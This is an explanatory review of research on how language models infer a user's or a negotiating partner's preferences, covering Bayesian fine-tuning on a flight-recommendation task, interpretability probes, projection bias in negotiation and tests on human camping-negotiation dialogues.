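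| Set | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:12 pm, 30 min, 1 stop, $190 | 3:36 pm, 12 h 12 min, 2 stops, $460 | 10:00 pm, 10 h 15 min, 2 stops, $640 | Flight 1 |
| 2 | 6:48 pm, 4 h 24 min, 1 stop, $370 | 7:36 am, 16 h 6 min, 1 stop, $100 | 10:00 pm, 20 h, no stops, $550 | Flight 2 |
| 3 | 10:00 pm, 30 min, 1 stop, $280 | 8:24 pm, 30 min, no stops, $910 | 6:00 am, 8 h 18 min, no stops, $370 | Flight 3 |

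Someone who cares only about price would also have made the first two choices, since each was the cheapest flight in its set. But that person would have taken flight 1 in the third set, so the third choice rules out this explanation.

When people took the model's place, 60% recommended the cheapest flight in the third set and 40% recommended the right one. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a habit of always picking the cheapest flight, although only a third of people picked it in the second set.

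### Little gain after the first choice

The scores are for the 100 new sets of flights that follow each round, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Who recommends | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoner | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
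| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

The best model, Llama 3 70B, needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian reasoner had after one. It was also the only model whose accuracy improved more than people's did, by 13 percentage points compared with 8.

The comparison with people is rough because the 720 participants worked with only 48 of the 624 users, and the researchers scored their recommendations on the flights in the game instead of on the 100 new sets. After each round, the participants also rated what they thought the user wanted, and these ratings became steadily more accurate.

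Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma 2 9B without training it. Asking it to think step by step raised its final accuracy only from 37% to 39%. It scored 36% when given the flights as plain numbers, so the difficulty wasn't in reading times and prices. With 30 rounds instead of five, it still scored 37%. They ran these checks on no other model, so step-by-step prompting or a longer history might help a larger one more.

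Gemma had learned something about the user's preferences. When the researchers asked it to rate them and applied the Bayesian reasoner's decision rule to its ratings, the resulting recommendations were right 48% of the time. But this fell to 43% after 30 rounds, so the extra choices didn't improve its ratings either.

In a further test, the researchers selected sets of flights by how much the user's choice would reveal about their preferences. With the most revealing sets, the Bayesian reasoner became almost perfectly accurate, but Gemma's accuracy stayed the same, so weak evidence doesn't explain the plateau.

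*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work for Google Research, explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose initial assumption was that users prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma's was that users are indifferent to most features but moderately prefer fewer stops. Gemma's final accuracy was lower for users whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions, as one would expect if it relied on those assumptions instead of the users' choices.

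### Would a newer model do better?

These models are old, and nobody appears to have published round-by-round results on the flight task for a current reasoning model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Value of Information*, which gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a harder version with eight features. The models saw five rounds of choices and could then question the user before making a recommendation. The study was about when a question is worth the user's time, so it doesn't show how much the models learned from each choice.

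Evidence from other tasks suggests that current models would improve more from round to round if they reason before answering. In the protein test by Filbry and colleagues, models that answered without reasoning fell further behind the exact reasoner as evidence came in, and by the end they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact reasoner through all six experiments. It also kept its probabilities mostly consistent over ten answers in a game of 20 Questions.

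*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates choosing what evidence to collect from drawing a conclusion from it. When gpt-oss 20b reasoned longer, its losses from poor conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor evidence-gathering fell by only 3.0. An abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, reports this pattern across a broad set of models. In the flight task, the researchers choose the flights, so the model only has to draw conclusions.

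A model that gets better at inferring a person's type may still not get better at predicting their choices. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw a person's film ratings, with titles and genres hidden. As the ratings accumulated, larger models gave more and more probability to the right type of user, but they didn't reliably use this to predict the next rating. The larger models could also overreact when the evidence was lopsided, while smaller models reacted too little.

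A current model that can write code could program the Bayesian reasoner, which has only 624 users to check. It would first have to guess that users add up four preferences and always choose the option with the best total, because this isn't in the task's instructions.

### Why good guesses teach more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on example conversations, ten for each of the 624 users. They compared two kinds of example. In oracle training, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian training, it recommends the Bayesian reasoner's best guess, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

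The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle training | Bayesian training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Both kinds of training taught the models to improve from round to round, but training on imperfect guesses worked better than training on the right answers for all three models. Bayesian-trained Gemma was within a percentage point of the reasoner it copied after one choice, and five points behind after five. The test used new flights but the same 624 users as training, so these scores alone don't show that the models could handle unfamiliar preferences.

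Models learn better from the Bayesian reasoner, which makes mistakes, than from the oracle, which never does, probably because the right answer often depends on information the model doesn't have. In the first round, the model has no information about the user, but oracle training trains it to recommend flight 1 for one user and flight 3 for another, even when the conversation so far is identical. The Bayesian reasoner's guess depends only on the choices so far, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

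Qiu and colleagues report that more examples brought no significant improvement, but they don't say which kind of training they tried this with. If noisy answers were the whole problem, averaging over more examples should help.

They did rule out two simpler explanations using Gemma. The first was that any wrong answers might help by stopping the model from memorising its examples. To test this, they repeated oracle training with a random wrong flight in 40% of the recommendations, roughly the Bayesian reasoner's error rate, and Gemma reached only 45%. The second was that the Bayesian reasoner had an unfair advantage because it correctly assumed that all kinds of users were equally common. When the researchers gave the reasoner starting assumptions opposite to Gemma's own, Gemma still reached 66% after training on the reasoner's guesses, compared with 61% after oracle training.

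Bayesian-trained Gemma was also more accurate than the Bayesian reasoner when simulated users chose the wrong flight between about 10% and 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust than formulas, but their Bayesian reasoner used the strict rule, which makes no allowance for mistakes. A reasoner using the exponential rule described earlier might have been as accurate as Gemma.

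### Hotels, shirts and beds

To test whether the models had learned a general skill, the researchers tried them on other tasks without further training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task and also includes price, but its other features are new: distance from the centre, rating and amenities. The shopping task uses real product descriptions, and each simulated user wants a product with a few specific attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL.

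The table gives accuracy after five rounds. The last column shows the Bayesian reasoner's score for hotels and, for shopping, the score of the same model trained directly on shopping.

| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle training on flights | Bayesian training on flights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
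| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

Much of the skill carried over to other tasks. For Gemma, Bayesian training closed 89% of the gap to the Bayesian reasoner on flights and 66% on hotels. On shopping, it closed 63% of the gap to a model trained directly on shopping. The models also did much better than their untrained versions on flights with two to eight features, some of which never appeared in training.

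The shopping results also qualify the finding that untrained models stop learning after one choice. Untrained Gemma rose from 46% after the first round to 54% after the fifth, and Llama from 50% to 59%. Perhaps it's easier to notice that someone keeps choosing machine-washable shirts than to work out how much more they would pay for an earlier flight. Issue weights also describe how much of one thing a person would give up for another, so the hotel results are a better guide than the shopping results to how well the skill would transfer to negotiation.

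### Does the trained model hold beliefs about the user?

A model could make good recommendations without estimating what the user wants, for instance by picking flights that resemble earlier choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to see how they reach their recommendations. By a "belief" they mean the probabilities given to each possible preference. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the one before:

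- The model recommends what the Bayesian reasoner would recommend.
- Its internal states contain the Bayesian reasoner's beliefs.
- Changing those beliefs changes the recommendation accordingly.
- The model gets from beliefs to a recommendation by the Bayesian reasoner's rule, which picks the flight with the highest expected utility.

Bayesian-trained Gemma met the first requirement fairly well. It agreed with the Bayesian reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for oracle-trained Gemma, while the untrained model was close to the chance rate of 33%. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference, as it should, because the order carries no information about fixed preferences.

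The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Bayesian reasoner, it gave the reasoner's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model.

To test the second requirement, the researchers tried to predict the Bayesian reasoner's beliefs about the user with linear probes. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in each layer. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. If such a simple formula can predict the beliefs, the numbers must contain that information in an accessible form.

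The probes began to succeed in the middle layers, between about the 15th and the 25th of 42. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the probes' error as a divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the beliefs after four choices, the error was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. Spreading the probability evenly over all possible preferences would give about 0.66, and the probes did little better than that on the untrained model. So the information came from the models' training rather than from the probes' own computation.

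The probes also let the researchers separate poor beliefs from poor use of them. They applied the Bayesian reasoner's decision rule to the beliefs they had read from each model. For the Bayesian-trained model, the resulting choices agreed with the Bayesian reasoner's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own choices. For the oracle-trained model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. The oracle-trained model therefore held information about the user that it didn't fully use, while the Bayesian-trained model was limited mainly by the quality of its beliefs.

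### Changing a belief from inside

Probes show that information is present, but the model might not use it to reach its recommendation, so the third requirement calls for an experiment. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian reasoner assigned the highest probability to a given preference, for example for long flights, and averaged the model's internal numbers over them. During a new conversation, they mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own numbers. If the model bases its recommendations on this information, it should now recommend what the Bayesian reasoner would recommend to someone who likes long flights.

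The recommendation should change in only about a third of cases, so the researchers averaged the success rate in those cases with the rate in cases where it should stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 0.77. Oracle-trained Gemma scored 0.52, or 0.54 based on the paper's separate results for each feature, so its recommendations barely responded to the edited belief. Random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect on the Bayesian-trained model, so its changes weren't just a response to any disturbance.

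The researchers then swapped the averages between the two models. The oracle-trained model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the Bayesian-trained model's average, while the Bayesian-trained model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 with the oracle-trained model's average. The gap therefore seems to come partly from better beliefs and partly from better use of them. Training could also have changed how each model encodes the same belief, and that mismatch might explain some of the loss.

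These results support the claim that something like a belief about the user affects what Bayesian-trained Gemma recommends, but they don't show that the model calculates with Bayes' rule. The edit worked well only when it covered many pieces of text and several layers at once, so the researchers haven't found a single place where the model stores its estimate. The averages may also contain more than beliefs, because conversations with users who like long flights also have long flights among the earlier choices. The edit could therefore be altering the model's record of those choices instead of a conclusion drawn from them.

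Another experiment suggests that Bayesian-trained Gemma goes back to the earlier choices and works out the user's preferences largely afresh each time. When the researchers blocked the connections it needed to look back over all the choices at once, leaving it only a running estimate to update, its agreement with the Bayesian reasoner fell from 84% to 56%. When they blocked the running estimate and let the model look back, agreement fell less, to 68%.

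The findings also vary between models. Editing beliefs had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen, even though Bayesian training had raised Qwen's accuracy on flights from 37% to 68%. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, recommendations based on Qwen's own ratings of the user's preferences were right 34% of the time before training and only 36% after. The probes could still read useful beliefs from Qwen's internal states, but neither the edits nor the ratings show that Qwen used them. A negotiating model trained in this way might make better offers without accurately reporting to its user what the other side wants.

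### A teacher for negotiation

Bayesian training teaches a model to copy a Bayesian reasoner, which is harder to build for negotiation than for flight choices. The flight user always picks the best flight, but a tenant's offers also depend on how quickly they concede and whether they are bluffing. The bluffing tenant fooled the Bayesian method that assumed a fixed concession schedule, and a model trained on that method's guesses would probably learn to make the same mistake. The test with opposite starting assumptions does little to show otherwise, because its reasoner was wrong about what users tend to want but still right about how they choose.

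What a model is trained on also matters. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian reasoner's estimate of the user's preferences, its estimates led to the right flight 79% of the time, but its recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both estimates and recommendations raised the second figure to 78% and left the first at 79%. This may help explain why the negotiator that Cui and Lin trained wrote down reasonable estimates of its partner's priorities but hardly used them. A landlord's model would probably need examples of good offers as well as good estimates.

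The flight task also scores only predicted choices, not estimates of the preference weights. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) includes an exercise closer to a negotiator's problem. The model has to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a film fan cares about each of several attributes by asking which of two films they would prefer. The fan always answers consistently, so this exercise doesn't cover bluffing either.

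Some systems avoid the need for training by using a formula to update their estimates. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model supplies only the starting estimate, such as how much a typical customer would pay for a feature, and a Bayesian program revises it after each choice. On most of the datasets, information about the particular customer added little to the model's general knowledge of the task. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several written guesses about what a user wants from a chatbot. A language model scores the available answers under each guess, and a fixed rule then shifts weight towards the guesses that best predicted the user's selection.

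Both systems should learn as readily from a fifth choice as from the first, whether or not the language model can. For a landlord, the formula would still need an assumption about why the tenant made each offer.

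## What distorts a model's reading of its partner?

The biggest known distortion is the model's own preferences. When Li and colleagues changed only the model's preferences, its accuracy in identifying the partner's top priority changed by 15 percentage points, about three times the effect of rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone. This evidence comes entirely from simulations between language models.

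### One transcript, nine readings

Li and colleagues generated 40 scenarios in which two sides negotiate over five issues. The sides never share a top priority. They want the same outcome on one issue and opposite outcomes on another, which matters equally to both. Models from two families negotiated 160 times, and the researchers then froze the transcripts.

A single reader model answered 2,880 questionnaires about the partner, called probes, nine for each side of each negotiation. Each probe contains the list of issues, a private table of points for the reader and a frozen transcript. Each comparison changes one factor and keeps the evidence the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that factor.

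In the unaltered version, the reader took the place of one of the negotiators. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.491, which means it put about three quarters of the pairs of issues in the right order. Its estimates of the reservation value were off by 22.9 points out of 100. Every true value was 30, so answering 50 every time would have given a smaller error of 20 points.

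### Changing only the reader's own preferences

The projection test works like this:

1. Take a frozen transcript and choose the side whose preferences the reader has to infer.
2. Tell the reader that it is an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind. A negotiator with a new table of points would find that its own past offers no longer made sense, but an outsider has made no offers.
3. Give the reader a table identical to the partner's and ask what the partner wants most.
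4. Ask again with the same transcript and an inverted table, in which the partner's most important issues matter least to the reader.

Nothing about the partner changes between steps 3 and 4, so a model that relied only on the evidence would infer the partner's preferences equally accurately at both steps.

| Reader's own preferences | Partner's top priority right |
|---|---|
| Same as the partner's | 66.6% |
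| Neutral reader | 53.8% |
| Inverted | 51.6% |

The 15-point gap is evidence of projection, or attributing one's own preferences to the partner. The gap ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 points, regardless of which model family wrote the transcript or which side the reader was asked about.

Projection could make the landlord miss the best trade for both sides. The landlord gives the lease length a weight of 0.6, the rent 0.3 and the move-in date 0.1. Suppose the landlord's model assumes that the tenant has the same weights. In the best trade, the landlord gets a long lease and the tenant gets the rent and move-in date they want. That trade is worth 0.8 to the tenant, but the model would estimate its value to them at 0.4. Since splitting every difference would score 0.5, the model would probably never propose the trade.

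People make the same mistake. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) reports three experiments with multi-issue negotiations, in which people estimated the other side's priorities from their own and ignored its actual priorities. This makes a conflict look worse than it is, because each side thinks the other will fight hardest over the issues that it cares about most itself.

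A program generated the preferences in this test, and the reader's table contained no information about the partner. A landlord's preferences are also a poor guide to a tenant's, since the two want different things from the same flat. In other cases, one's own preferences can be a reasonable clue. For example, someone who knows nothing about a stranger may sensibly guess that the stranger also likes cheap flights.

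### Why similar partners make a model look skilful

When the model shared its partner's preferences, projecting its own preferences onto the partner happened to give the right answer, but the model didn't understand the partner any better. The same model would therefore score about 67% on a benchmark of similar pairs and about 52% on one of opposed pairs, even though its ability to infer preferences hadn't changed. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for similar and opposed pairs separately.

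Compared with the neutral reader, matching preferences raised accuracy by 12.8 points, while inverted ones lowered it by only 2.2. Li and colleagues think the model falls back on its own preferences when the evidence is inconclusive, and a rough calculation supports them. If the neutral reader can infer the answer from the evidence in some cases and picks one of the five issues at random in the rest, its 53.8% accuracy implies that it infers the answer in 42% of cases and guesses in 58%. Suppose a reader with its own preferences replaces 28% of those guesses with its own top priority. With matching preferences it would score 66.6%, as observed. With inverted ones it would score 50.6%, close to the observed 51.6%, because most of the guesses it replaced would have been wrong anyway. If it substituted its own priority just as often when it could infer the answer, the inverted score would fall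 to 39%.

The neutral reader, which had no stake to project, was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the negotiator, so projection explains only a small part of the errors. Li and colleagues suggest making the model state a view of the partner before it sees its own side's preferences. They haven't tested this, and the gap between the two scores suggests it might add only two or three percentage points in their scenarios.

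The remaining errors could arise because the model misreads the transcripts or because the transcripts don't contain enough information to infer the partner's preferences. Nobody can calculate how much each cause contributes, because the negotiators were language models and followed no known rule.

An outsider's view helps people more. In *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995), neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice interests that the two sides shared. When observers were more involved, partisan ones judged less accurately and neutral ones more accurately. Thompson measured something different from Li and colleagues, so the contrast is loose. For a language model, being "the negotiator" is only a sentence in the prompt, which may be why the role made so little difference.

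### Projection in a word game

Li and colleagues gave all their probes to one reader model, so another model might project more or less. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from a game without bargaining, in which 14 models each played with a copy of themselves. The two players have different professions and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

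If only the tailor knows the other player's profession, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cloth. In this case, most models coordinated on the expected word only 20% to 30% of the time, often because the informed player failed to account for what the other didn't know. If neither player knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession. Most models almost never coordinated on it with ordinary prompts, but did so 10% to 30% of the time when the prompt told them to think about what each player knew. In nearly all the failures, at least one player had picked the word that suited its own profession.

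Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly when at least one player knew the other's profession. It struggled when neither did, unless it was prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Projection therefore seems to vary a lot between models, and the right instruction can reduce it in a strong model. Rocca and colleagues used only ten sets of words, and the players projected their knowledge and associations rather than issue weights. Many models also correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

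### Polite partners and senior partners

To test the effect of tone, Li and colleagues had the partner's messages rewritten in assertive and accommodating styles. The rewriting had to preserve every claim, number and position, and the offers stayed the same. The reader identified the top priority 52.5% of the time from the assertive messages and 47.2% from the accommodating ones. The 95% interval for this 5.3-point gap runs from 1.9 to 9.1, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. Perhaps a priority is easier to recognise when it is restated firmly, as when a tenant insists on an earlier date instead of saying it would be lovely if it's no trouble.

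A partner's tone may harm a model's bargaining more than its estimate of the partner. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of simulated partners for price negotiations. The partners in each pair had similar economic behaviour, but one's language gave real hints about whether it was conciliatory or aggressive, while the other's gave few. All 13 models did worse against the partners who gave real hints. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For four of the models, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

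According to Zhang and colleagues, the models conceded too much to warm partners and reacted badly to pressure. The frontier models' combined error about the partner's reservation value, urgency and stance stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and stance contributed the most. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with real ones from Amazon, the penalty for hints shrank for all 11 models they retested, probably because a public reference price was more reliable evidence than the partner's manner.

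Status had a different effect from tone. When Li and colleagues labelled the partner as senior or junior, the share of correct top priorities didn't change (the interval runs from −2.8 to 2.8 points). But the reader's estimate of the reservation value, the least the partner would accept, was 1.1 points higher under the senior label, although the label was unrelated to the true value.

The error in that estimate grew by almost exactly as much as the estimate itself. This can happen only if nearly all the estimates were already too high, which would put a typical one at about 53 when the truth was 30. A landlord's model with this bias would give away too much. The seniority label made the bias slightly worse, but most of it was there without the label.

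Li and colleagues chose seniority to avoid building a test around stereotypes. Their result doesn't show that a model would also ignore a partner's sex, age or nationality when estimating priorities.

### The interest both sides shared

The models reached agreement in 154 of the 160 frozen negotiations (96.2%) and never broke the rules of the exchange. But in 76.6% of the deals, they failed to settle on the best option for the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. It's as if the tenant and the landlord both wanted the lease to start on 1 June but signed for 15 June.

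Only one deal (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. This test is strict, since a deal fails it even if only one small improvement was possible. The value lost is more informative: on average, the deals left 20.5% of the possible joint value unclaimed.

The comparison with random deals is the most damaging. Li and colleagues drew deals at random from all those that both sides would have accepted. The negotiated deals were efficient about as often as the random ones and got the shared issue right about as often, so the conversation added nothing on these two measures.

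People miss shared interests too. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators start out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learn otherwise within a few minutes, but a substantial number never notice an issue on which both sides agree. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. They add that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible.

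A missed shared interest doesn't prove a misreading, because the models may have read each other correctly and bargained badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives reason to suspect this, since its negotiators often failed to use what they knew about their partner.

### Predicting the partner's belief

In the last kind of probe, the reader had to predict what its partner believed about the reader. In the rental example, the landlord's model would predict which issue the tenant thinks matters most to the landlord. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with the answer the reader gave when it took the partner's place. The two matched 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

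Li and colleagues conclude that the models track the conversation much better than the preferences behind it. Both sides can see the same transcript, so each can work out what the other would infer from it, even when it is misleading.

If the partner's belief was right 51.2% of the time and the reader predicted that belief correctly 72.5% of the time, then in at least 21% of cases the reader correctly predicted a mistaken belief. It did so even though it had a table of its own true priorities. This ability is useful because a negotiator who notices a misunderstanding can correct or exploit it.

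But the same model gave both sets of answers, so it may have matched the partner's belief so often because it was predicting its own reading of a transcript. Two different models, or a model and a person, might agree much less. The answers are also only verbal reports, collected after the negotiation.

### Estimates that contradict each other

Asking a model for issue weights assumes that its judgments about a person are consistent enough for one set of numbers to describe them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that it was false.

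They gave six models written descriptions of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One kind asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other presents two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. If V is what an item is worth to the user in dollars, the answers should obey this rule:

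price change = (V of second item − its price) − (V of first item − its price)

The tenant's true weights make a 1 June start worth $120 a month more in rent than a 1 July start. A consistent model might estimate that the tenant would pay at most $1,600 a month from 1 July and $1,720 from 1 June. If the rents are $1,400 and $1,500, the tenant gains $200 a month from the July lease and $220 from the June one, so the June rent could rise by $20 before the tenant was indifferent between them. If a model gives those two maximums but answers $80 when asked directly how much the June rent could rise, it has implied that the earlier start is worth $180, and no single set of values fits all its answers.

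This changes the weights a great deal. The move-in date weighs 0.6 times as much as the rent at $120, which is correct, but 0.9 times as much at $180. If the landlord raised the June rent to $1,560, one answer implies that the tenant would still choose June, and the other that they would switch to July.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate chats and averaged the answers, to keep random variation from looking like contradiction. They then found the dollar values that best fitted all the averages. The first three columns of results show the typical remaining error as a share of the price. The last two show how often, across 48 pairs of offers, the two kinds of question led to clearly different answers, and how often the answers clearly favoured opposite offers.

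| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers differ | Choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

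None of the six models gave answers that a single set of values could explain. Qwen had the fewest clear contradictions but the largest error on hotels, so its answers were probably more variable, not more consistent, and variable answers make a contradiction harder to establish. The hotel figures are high partly because the design included only three hotel rooms, so the fit had three values to adjust, compared with 19 for flights.

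The test is lenient on the models because it lets each item have any value. Issue weights are more restrictive. They require an item's value to be a sum over its features, so they can't fit the answers any better if rent counts in proportion to its price.

A weight that a model reports is therefore best treated as its answer to one question, since another question about the same tenant might have produced a different number. The direction of a preference is more reliable than its size, because the answers often differed but seldom reversed the choice. The landlord's model could use both kinds of question and take the gap between the answers as a minimum margin of error.

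The audit involved no negotiation or real users. Each question came in a fresh chat, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. People also contradict themselves when asked what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, so it's unknown whether the models are less consistent than the users they were describing.

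## How well do models read real people?

Given transcripts of people negotiating over camping supplies, the best published models can name a person's top priority about four times out of five, compared with one in three by chance. But those people had only three issues to settle, and researchers had assigned their priorities. Limited searches in early December 2026 found no published score for the harder case, in which a language model negotiates live with a person and researchers compare its estimate with that person's preferences.

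### People don't concede on schedule

The counting and Bayesian methods assume that a partner opens with their favourite deal and then concedes fairly steadily, but people are less consistent. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, the November 2026 paper, 66 university students in Türkiye each negotiated twice with a humanoid robot about a shared holiday. They had ten minutes to agree on the destination, accommodation, activities and season, and needed about eight rounds on average.

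The students ranked the issues and options themselves, and the software weighted the issues by rank at 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04. The researchers compared each offer with the same student's previous one. In one session, the robot read the student's face with a fixed model, and in the other it used a model that adapted to that student.

| Change from the student's last offer | Fixed model | Adaptive model |
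|---|---|---|
| Student loses, robot gains | 28% | 37% |
| Both lose | 21% | 21% |
| Student gains, robot loses | 23% | 19% |
| Both gain | 18% | 15% |
| Robot gains, no change for student | 4% | 4% |
| No change for either | 6% | 4% |

A new offer was worth less to the student than the last one only 49% to 58% of the time, and worth more 34% to 41% of the time. The weights may explain some of this, since a student who ranked the destination first and the season last may not have cared twelve times as much about the destination as about the season.

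Simply counting changes can give misleading results when a person takes back a concession. Suppose the tenant asks for $1,400 from 1 June for 12 months, moves to 18 months, then moves the date to 15 June, then back to 1 June. With the same timing as in the earlier example, the frequency method gives the rent a weight of 0.5 and the other two issues 0.25 each. It counts the return to 1 June as a second sign that the date is negotiable, although the tenant was taking back a concession.

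People also tend to concede in bursts and then hold firm, according to *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with language models in a price negotiation. The people opened at about $230,000, near the middle of the range both sides could accept, and settled there. The language models playing buyers all opened at $225,000, the seller's limit. Someone who opens with a fair split reveals little about their ideal deal, but the Bayesian method would treat that opening as the deal they most wanted.

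Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, write that people often change their behaviour because of fatigue, emotion or how the other side acts. If a tenant turns down a good offer because the landlord was rude, no set of issue weights will explain the refusal.

### Campers with assigned priorities

Most tests on human conversations use CaSiNo, the camping negotiations over three packages each of food, water and firewood. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) reports that CaSiNo's makers assigned priorities to participants at random, then asked them to justify those priorities with reasons from their own experience. Someone whose top priority was food had to explain why they would need food most on a camping trip.

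These reasons often reveal people's priorities indirectly. In one conversation, a camper asks for all the food because they are staying an extra night, wants some extra water after getting muddy, and offers to give up all the firewood. A reader would guess that the camper ranks food first, water second, and firewood last. But CaSiNo participants were encouraged to use the reasons they had prepared, so these conversations may reveal more than an ordinary negotiation would.

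The dialogues in Deal or No Deal, which Lewis and colleagues released in 2017, contain fewer clues about preferences. Two people divide books, hats and balls, and each person is privately assigned point values for the items. They have no natural reason to need any particular item, so they mostly exchange offers. In one example, a hat is worth five times as much as a book, so the dataset could test whether a model infers how much more a person values one item than another, as well as the order of their preferences. Chawla and colleagues used it only to predict the order.

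In both collections, each person's priorities stay fixed throughout the negotiation, so neither includes people who work out what they want as they talk. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may not hold in real negotiations.

### Predicting the order from part of a conversation

Chawla and colleagues built a model that uses a conversation up to a given point to rank the partner's three issues by priority. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, turns each utterance into numbers. A second stage combines the utterances so far and scores each issue from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring issue is the predicted top priority.

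During training, the model pays a penalty for every pair of issues that it doesn't separate clearly enough in the right direction:

penalty = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the more important issue − score of the less important one))

The penalty disappears once the more important issue leads by at least 0.3. Chawla and colleagues added two kinds of training data to the camping conversations. They turned the participants' prepared reasons into short artificial dialogues, and they rewrote the Deal or No Deal conversations so that books became food, hats became water and balls became firewood. A model trained on this extra data and half of the camping conversations matched one trained on all of the camping conversations alone.

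After five utterances from the partner, which is nearly everything a partner says in CaSiNo, the model identified the partner's top priority 82.8% of the time and the full order of priorities 63.6% of the time. Averaged over one to five utterances, with more weight on the early ones, the figures were 70.0% and 48.7%. A version trained only on the rewritten Deal or No Deal conversations got the full order right 45.2% of the time after five utterances, so some of the skill carries over from one subject to another.

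The kind of talk matters as well as the amount. On Deal or No Deal itself, the model predicted the partner's full order of priorities with 63.6% accuracy after two utterances from the partner. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Chawla and colleagues left out very short conversations and those with tied priorities, but a couple of blunt offers may reveal about as much as five turns of friendly chat about camping.

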